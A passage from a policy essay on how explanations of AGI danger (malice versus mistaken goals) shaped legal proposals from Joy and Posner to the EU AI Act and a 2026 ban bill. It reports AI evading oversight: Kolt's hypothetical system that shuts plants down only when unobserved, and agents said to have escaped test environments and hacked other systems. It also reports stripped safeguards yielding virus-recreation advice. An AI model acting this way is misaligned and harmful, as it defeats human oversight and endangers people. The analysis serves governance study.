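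The explanation of the danger also changes which laboratories a government has to worry about. A laboratory with decent staff may seem safe if the danger is malice, but any laboratory can cause a disaster if the danger is a mistaken goal. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the White House committee called general AI. It makes the related point that it is not enough for some AGIs to be safe, because the others can still do the damage. Grants like McGinnis's would therefore not be enough by themselves, as Scherer also argued.

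The explanation of the danger makes the most difference to an inspector's work. Scherer, who had read Russell and Bostrom, suggested standards for "goal alignment", which Wilson's laboratory rules lacked. This is the clearest case in the period where an explanation of the danger affected the details of a proposed law.

Musk's request passes the test in either direction. Whether or not he meant the demon literally, he asked for the same oversight.

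### Agreement about the danger, disagreement about the law

People who shared an explanation often wanted different policies. Yudkowsky, Hibbard, Russell and Scherer all thought a machine could be dangerous without being hostile. Yudkowsky opposed regulation, Hibbard wanted it, Russell preferred research and Scherer proposed a system based on liability. Sotala and Yampolskiy also mention Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who preferred open-source development of safe AGI to regulation. Conversely, Russell and McGinnis both preferred research funding to regulation, although they disagreed about what people feared.

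In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, first written in 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) asked in which direction superintelligence should move the policies people already hold, rather than arguing for a particular law. A government that gives a goal the weight *X* today might need to give it a different weight, *f(X)*, in the special circumstances of superintelligence. They looked for cases where *f* moves almost everyone the same way. One is safety. If the machines might cause human extinction, any government should put more effort into safety than it now puts into preventing technological accidents. Another is avoiding a race, in which developers would spend less on safety and refuse to wait for tests.

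There are also arguments against delay. Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that superintelligence might greatly extend human life, so people who care about their own survival may want it to arrive in time to save them. They also suggested that letting one actor get far enough ahead to stabilise the world in an emergency could help. McGinnis had wanted a head start for friendly AI for a similar reason. People who accept the mistaken-goals explanation therefore have more reason to support safety work, but may still disagree about speed, secrecy and who should lead.

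### Why the authors chose the policies they did

Beliefs about timing, enforcement and rivalry explain more of these choices than beliefs about the motives of machines.

Timing best explains the positions of Posner and the White House. Posner, a judge, thought robots could wait, but he was not simply hostile to regulation. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a law he proposed under which a federal board would review scientific projects in dangerous fields and forbid any that put human survival at undue risk. Timing cannot explain the position of McGinnis, who expected computers to match the brain's raw capacity by 2030, about the same date as Joy.

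A distant or uncertain date for AGI does not justify doing nothing either. Sotala and Yampolskiy compared AGI with an asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation. Even if one struck every 100,000 years, which is more often than in most models, the chance of a strike in any century would be only about 0.1 per cent. People still generally consider prevention worth studying.

Distrust of regulation explains Lerner's position better than anyone else's, since he opposed global governance as a response to asteroids as well as AI. It probably had some influence on the think tanks that warned against slowing AI down. It explains McGinnis's position less well, because he gave specific reasons why a ban on AI would fail.

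Those reasons were mostly about enforcement. Joy agreed that inspection would be very hard and proposed it anyway, so the difficulty alone did not decide the policy. McGinnis also thought researchers could build strong AI in a garage. Sotala and Yampolskiy were less sure, because the most advanced research tends to need large investments that even modest surveillance might detect. They also reported Carl Shulman's idea that machines could inspect laboratories for treaty violations and report nothing else, which would protect state secrets. McGinnis might have liked this idea, since he expected AI to help people assess every other dangerous technology.

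The explanation of the danger matters most for military rivalry. McGinnis used rivalry as an argument against restraint. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought an arms race was one of the worst possible outcomes, so they generally supported regulation. An example shows how both positions can make sense. Two countries compete to build a powerful AI, and the winner gains ten points while the loser loses ten. If both take care, or both hurry, each has an even chance of winning. If only one hurries, it wins 80 per cent of the time. In the last column of the table, every hurried AI also has a 5 per cent chance of escaping control, in which case both countries lose 100 points.

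| Choices | Average result if AI always obeys its builder | Average result if hurried AI may escape control |
|---|---|---|
| Both take care | 0 each | 0 each |
| One hurries | +6 for the hurried country, −6 for the other | +1 for the hurried country, −11 for the other |
| Both hurry | 0 each | About −10 each |

In both columns a country does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. A treaty that both countries kept would save each of them about ten points if AI may escape control, but it would gain them nothing on average if AI always obeys, because their average is zero with or without it. McGinnis was right that a rival might cheat, but because he thought friendly AI was within reach, he had less reason to notice what a successful treaty would be worth.

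The last explanation is that authors borrowed from laws they already knew. Joy took his inspections from arms control, Wilson took his laboratory rules from biology, McGinnis copied medical research grants, and Scherer adapted accident law. These sources explain the form of each proposal better than the authors' views on malice do. They also explain some of the gaps, since a lawyer will think first about compensation when starting from accidents and about containment when starting from viruses.

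### The options on the list in 2015

Sotala and Yampolskiy divided the proposals they found into actions by society, external restraints on machines, and ways of designing machines to be safe. They attributed the risk to indifference, writing that AGIs could threaten humanity without being "actively malevolent or hostile". Their list of actions by society is a fair guide to what a well-read lawyer could have considered by the end of the period.

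| Option in the survey | Closest proposal in the legal and policy texts |
|---|---|
| Do nothing, because AGI is distant or harmless | Posner and the White House, though both wanted more information |
| Make machines respect property and contracts | Electronic persons, in the European Parliament's draft |
| Encourage good values in society | Joy's oath, for scientists only |
| Review boards for research | Posner and Wilson |
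| Fund research on safety | McGinnis and the White House |
| Advance safety faster than capability | McGinnis's head start for friendly AI |
| Monitor research worldwide | Joy's and Wilson's inspections |
| Improve human abilities to keep up | None |
| Outlaw AGI | Joy, and Wilson as a possible result of precaution |
| Restrict computer hardware | None as a general policy, though Scherer considered limits during tests |

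The legal and policy texts covered most of the list. The most interesting gap is restricting hardware, which answers the objection about garages because a researcher in a garage still has to buy chips. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited the writer Gwern Branwen, who observed that progress in computer chips depends on a few very expensive factories, which governments can easily find and nobody can build in secret. Sotala and Yampolskiy nevertheless thought no form of relinquishment would work, because no country had permanently given up a technology with so many uses.

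The survey lists testing before release in its part for engineers, as a way for a laboratory to check its own machine, and not among its social options. The laboratory could mix questions with known answers among the real ones to test whether the machine is trustworthy, or leave something tempting where the machine is forbidden to take it. It could also run the machine in a simulated world before letting it affect the real one, although the philosopher David Chalmers warned that merely observing a simulation lets some information out. A lawyer could have turned this advice into a legal duty for every developer to run such tests and show the results to a regulator.

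Scherer came closest with his voluntary certificates, followed by the European draft with its ethics committees. Joy's and McGinnis's main proposals had no equivalent. Some lawyers also supported oversight of development, as Posner did with his review board and Wilson with registered laboratories, but lawyers seldom asked what an overseer should look for in a machine's objective.

Incident reporting received less attention. Wilson wanted annual safety reports and a duty to report colleagues who broke the rules, but none of these authors' main proposals was that developers should report machines that behaved unexpectedly. Such reports would have been especially useful against mistaken goals. Suppose a heating program leaves a bedroom dangerously cold in one flat in a thousand each winter. A landlord with ten flats will probably never see the fault. A regulator who receives reports from 10,000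 flats can expect ten cases in the first winter, enough to start asking what the program's objective leaves out.

These gaps probably exist because there were no machines to test. In 2010 there was no general-purpose AI whose odd behaviour anyone could report. A stronger belief in malice would not explain the gaps, because people also test and report on things they suspect of being hostile.

### Legal scholars who begin with alignment

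Legal scholars now treat the mistaken-goals explanation as a starting point. Arbel, Tokson and Lin devoted a whole part of *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) to the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI pursue its goals effectively while respecting human values. They covered the difficulty of specifying goals and Bostrom's two theses about intelligence and power-seeking. They considered their article among the first in legal scholarship to do this, though Scherer had described the same danger in 2016.

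The article opens with an example of misuse, so its argument does not rely on alignment alone. Researchers at MIT spent about $200 removing the safeguards from a language model that had cost Meta an estimated $5 million to train. When someone then asked for help obtaining the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it, the model gave step-by-step advice on recreating it. The article also discusses discrimination, fraud, unemployment and war.

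Arbel and colleagues concluded that governments should regulate AI as a technology, including during research and development, and not only its uses. Because nobody can be certain of the benefits or the harms, they recommended precaution, with oversight before a system causes damage. They also wanted lawsuits and international agreements. These proposals go well beyond Scherer's voluntary certificates, although Scherer explained the danger in nearly the same way. They are close to what Wilson proposed in 2013, although Wilson explained the danger very differently and mentioned mistaken goals in only half a sentence.

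Events probably account for some of the difference. Kolt (2024) pointed out in *Algorithmic Black Swans* that ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months of its release. By 2024, legislators had used the kind of machine that Scherer had written about as a future possibility.

Kolt wrote about large, unexpected harm from AI and explained alignment with the example of a system that saves energy at water treatment plants. If its only goal is to use less energy, it may stop powering the plants. The system may also not pursue the goal its designers specified. It might learn to shut plants down only when no operator is likely to notice. Kolt compared this to the legal problem of an agent who does not act in the interests of the person who hired them. Lawyers have long studied that problem, which can arise without malice when the agent has different aims from that person.

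Kolt proposed five principles for regulators. They should anticipate large-scale harm, use a varied set of measures, choose measures that can grow with the technology, keep experimenting, and give the worst outcomes more weight when comparing costs and benefits. The measures should be uncorrelated, meaning that they should not all fail for the same reason. If three independent checks each miss one dangerous system in five, only one in 125 gets past all three, but if all three use the same test, one in five still does. This matters particularly for mistaken goals, because examiners who share the designers' assumptions may overlook what the designers overlooked. Lerner had used a similar argument about groupthink to oppose global institutions. Kolt used variety to argue for better regulation, and he too borrowed from other fields, in his case public health, finance and climate policy.

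*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that states have a duty to protect the right to life. Since experts generally agree that the risk of extinction from AI is not zero, it concludes that states must act to reduce it. This argument doesn't depend on an AI's motives, and would apply equally to malicious machines, indifferent ones and a new virus. It can oblige a government to regulate, but officials would still need an explanation of the danger before they could write the rules.

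The newer scholarship therefore gives only limited support to the idea that a better account of the danger leads to stronger law. That account has made lawyers pay more attention to the development of AI and to machines' objectives. But a writer can argue for strong precautionary rules without it, and Scherer, who accepted it, did not want such rules.

### A regulator with power to refuse, and a bill to ban

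Governments have since taken up some of the options that earlier writers dismissed. Scherer did not want his agency to be able to keep a system off the market, but the European Commission has had that power over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can also evaluate the models and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission can impose these fines without anyone first having to prove an injury in court.

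The European Union's AI Act also includes the two options that were hardest to find before 2016. Article 55 requires providers of models it classes as a systemic risk to test them and report serious incidents. The Act's recitals mention both deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control related to alignment, so its drafters did not have to choose between human malice and mistaken goals. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* similarly lists several kinds of risk from such models, including that criminals may use them to write phishing messages or ransomware and that carefully worded prompts can get round providers' safeguards.

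The Act may have a gap where Scherer's critics would have expected one. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that, after AI agents from the two companies got out of their test environments and hacked other systems, some lawyers argued that the Act does not cover such testing because it exempts research. If they are right, the Commission can refuse a finished model but has less control during testing, when developers know least about what the model will do.

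Relinquishment has also returned as a policy proposal. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill is evidence that politicians now take a ban seriously, but it has not become law, so it provides no evidence that a ban would work.

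The old objections still apply to an American ban. It would not bind other countries, as McGinnis would point out. Goertzel and Pitt had argued, in the passage Sotala and Yampolskiy summarised, that no clear line separates AGI from more limited systems and that attempts to draw one had failed. Reason makes much the same complaint about the list of precursor traits in its headline. None of these objections depends on whether superintelligence would be hostile, so a legislator who wants a ban must answer them even if he or she is certain that the danger comes from mistaken goals.

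Bans and market restrictions are no longer unusual proposals. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review by the legal research institute LawAI, lists temporary and permanent pauses, licences, safety practices inside laboratories, controls on the inputs that AI developers need, new treaties, and international research centres.

### How much a metaphor can change

An author's mistake about what other people fear might affect policy even if it does not affect the author's own proposal. Legislators who read that critics of AI fear a scenario like *The Terminator* may decide the subject is not worth their time. This matters only if the way people describe AI changes what others want done about it.

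LawAI's review of this question, *AI is Like…*, collects 55 analogies for AI and describes five stages at which an analogy can have an influence, from what inventors choose to build to how judges interpret a law. Musk compared AI to a demon, which emphasises a force beyond human control. Russell described something very close to an optimisation process, a comparison that draws attention to the risk of choosing the wrong target.

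Much of the evidence consists of case histories. For more than a decade, the US military described the internet as "cyberspace", another area of conflict like land or sea, and LawAI's review credits this with supporting the creation of US Cyber Command. That is plausible, but a military that expected attacks on its computers might have created a command anyway. Frightening language has a mixed record. Vivid accounts of injuries helped campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines, but the phrase "killer robots" has been less successful.

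The influence is easier to see in court, because judges often have to decide which existing thing a new technology resembles. In the United States, a chatbot's maker may have some protection from liability for what the chatbot writes if a court treats it as a kind of search engine, but may have to pay if the court treats it as a provider of content. Calling AI a "product" similarly places it under product safety law, which, as LawAI notes, does not address risks during development. The word "product" may have limited proposals about AI more than any reference to Frankenstein did.

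Experiments on readers have found smaller effects. In a 2011 study that the review describes, people who read about crime as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health than people who read about it as a "beast" did. But most people in both groups favoured law and order.

*Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) found in an experiment that wording affected support for some rights. People were more supportive when a right was implied, as in a statement that nobody should be able to turn off AI programs, than when it was explicitly given to robots. The researchers saw similar trends in a smaller group of 164 people chosen to represent the US population.

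Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions about it. They analysed answers from 815 people in the United States, most of whom read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of these readers got a version written in human terms. They read, for example, that nobody understands how the models "think", while the other half read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Everyone answered questions before and after reading, such as who is responsible for harm and whether people might lose control of AI.

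The human terms made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of thirteen measures and was inconclusive on the other. A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, and afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. But the evidence that they became more worried about losing control was inconclusive.

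After reading the warnings, these people also described a chatbot in more human terms, although the statistical evidence for this was much weaker than for their change of opinion about society. If the effect is real, it suggests one way misattribution could start. A reader may retell a warning about AI as a story about a machine with a mind like ours, even if the person who gave the warning was careful to avoid that.

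Hou and colleagues tested a single reading session, and repeated exposure over years could have a larger effect. Their volunteers were not legislators or judges. The study also did not compare hostility with mistaken goals, since a machine described as "thinking" need not hate anyone. To measure how misattribution affects policy, researchers would have to give officials two otherwise identical warnings, one about an AI that wants to dominate people and one about an AI with a badly chosen goal, and ask which laws they would support.
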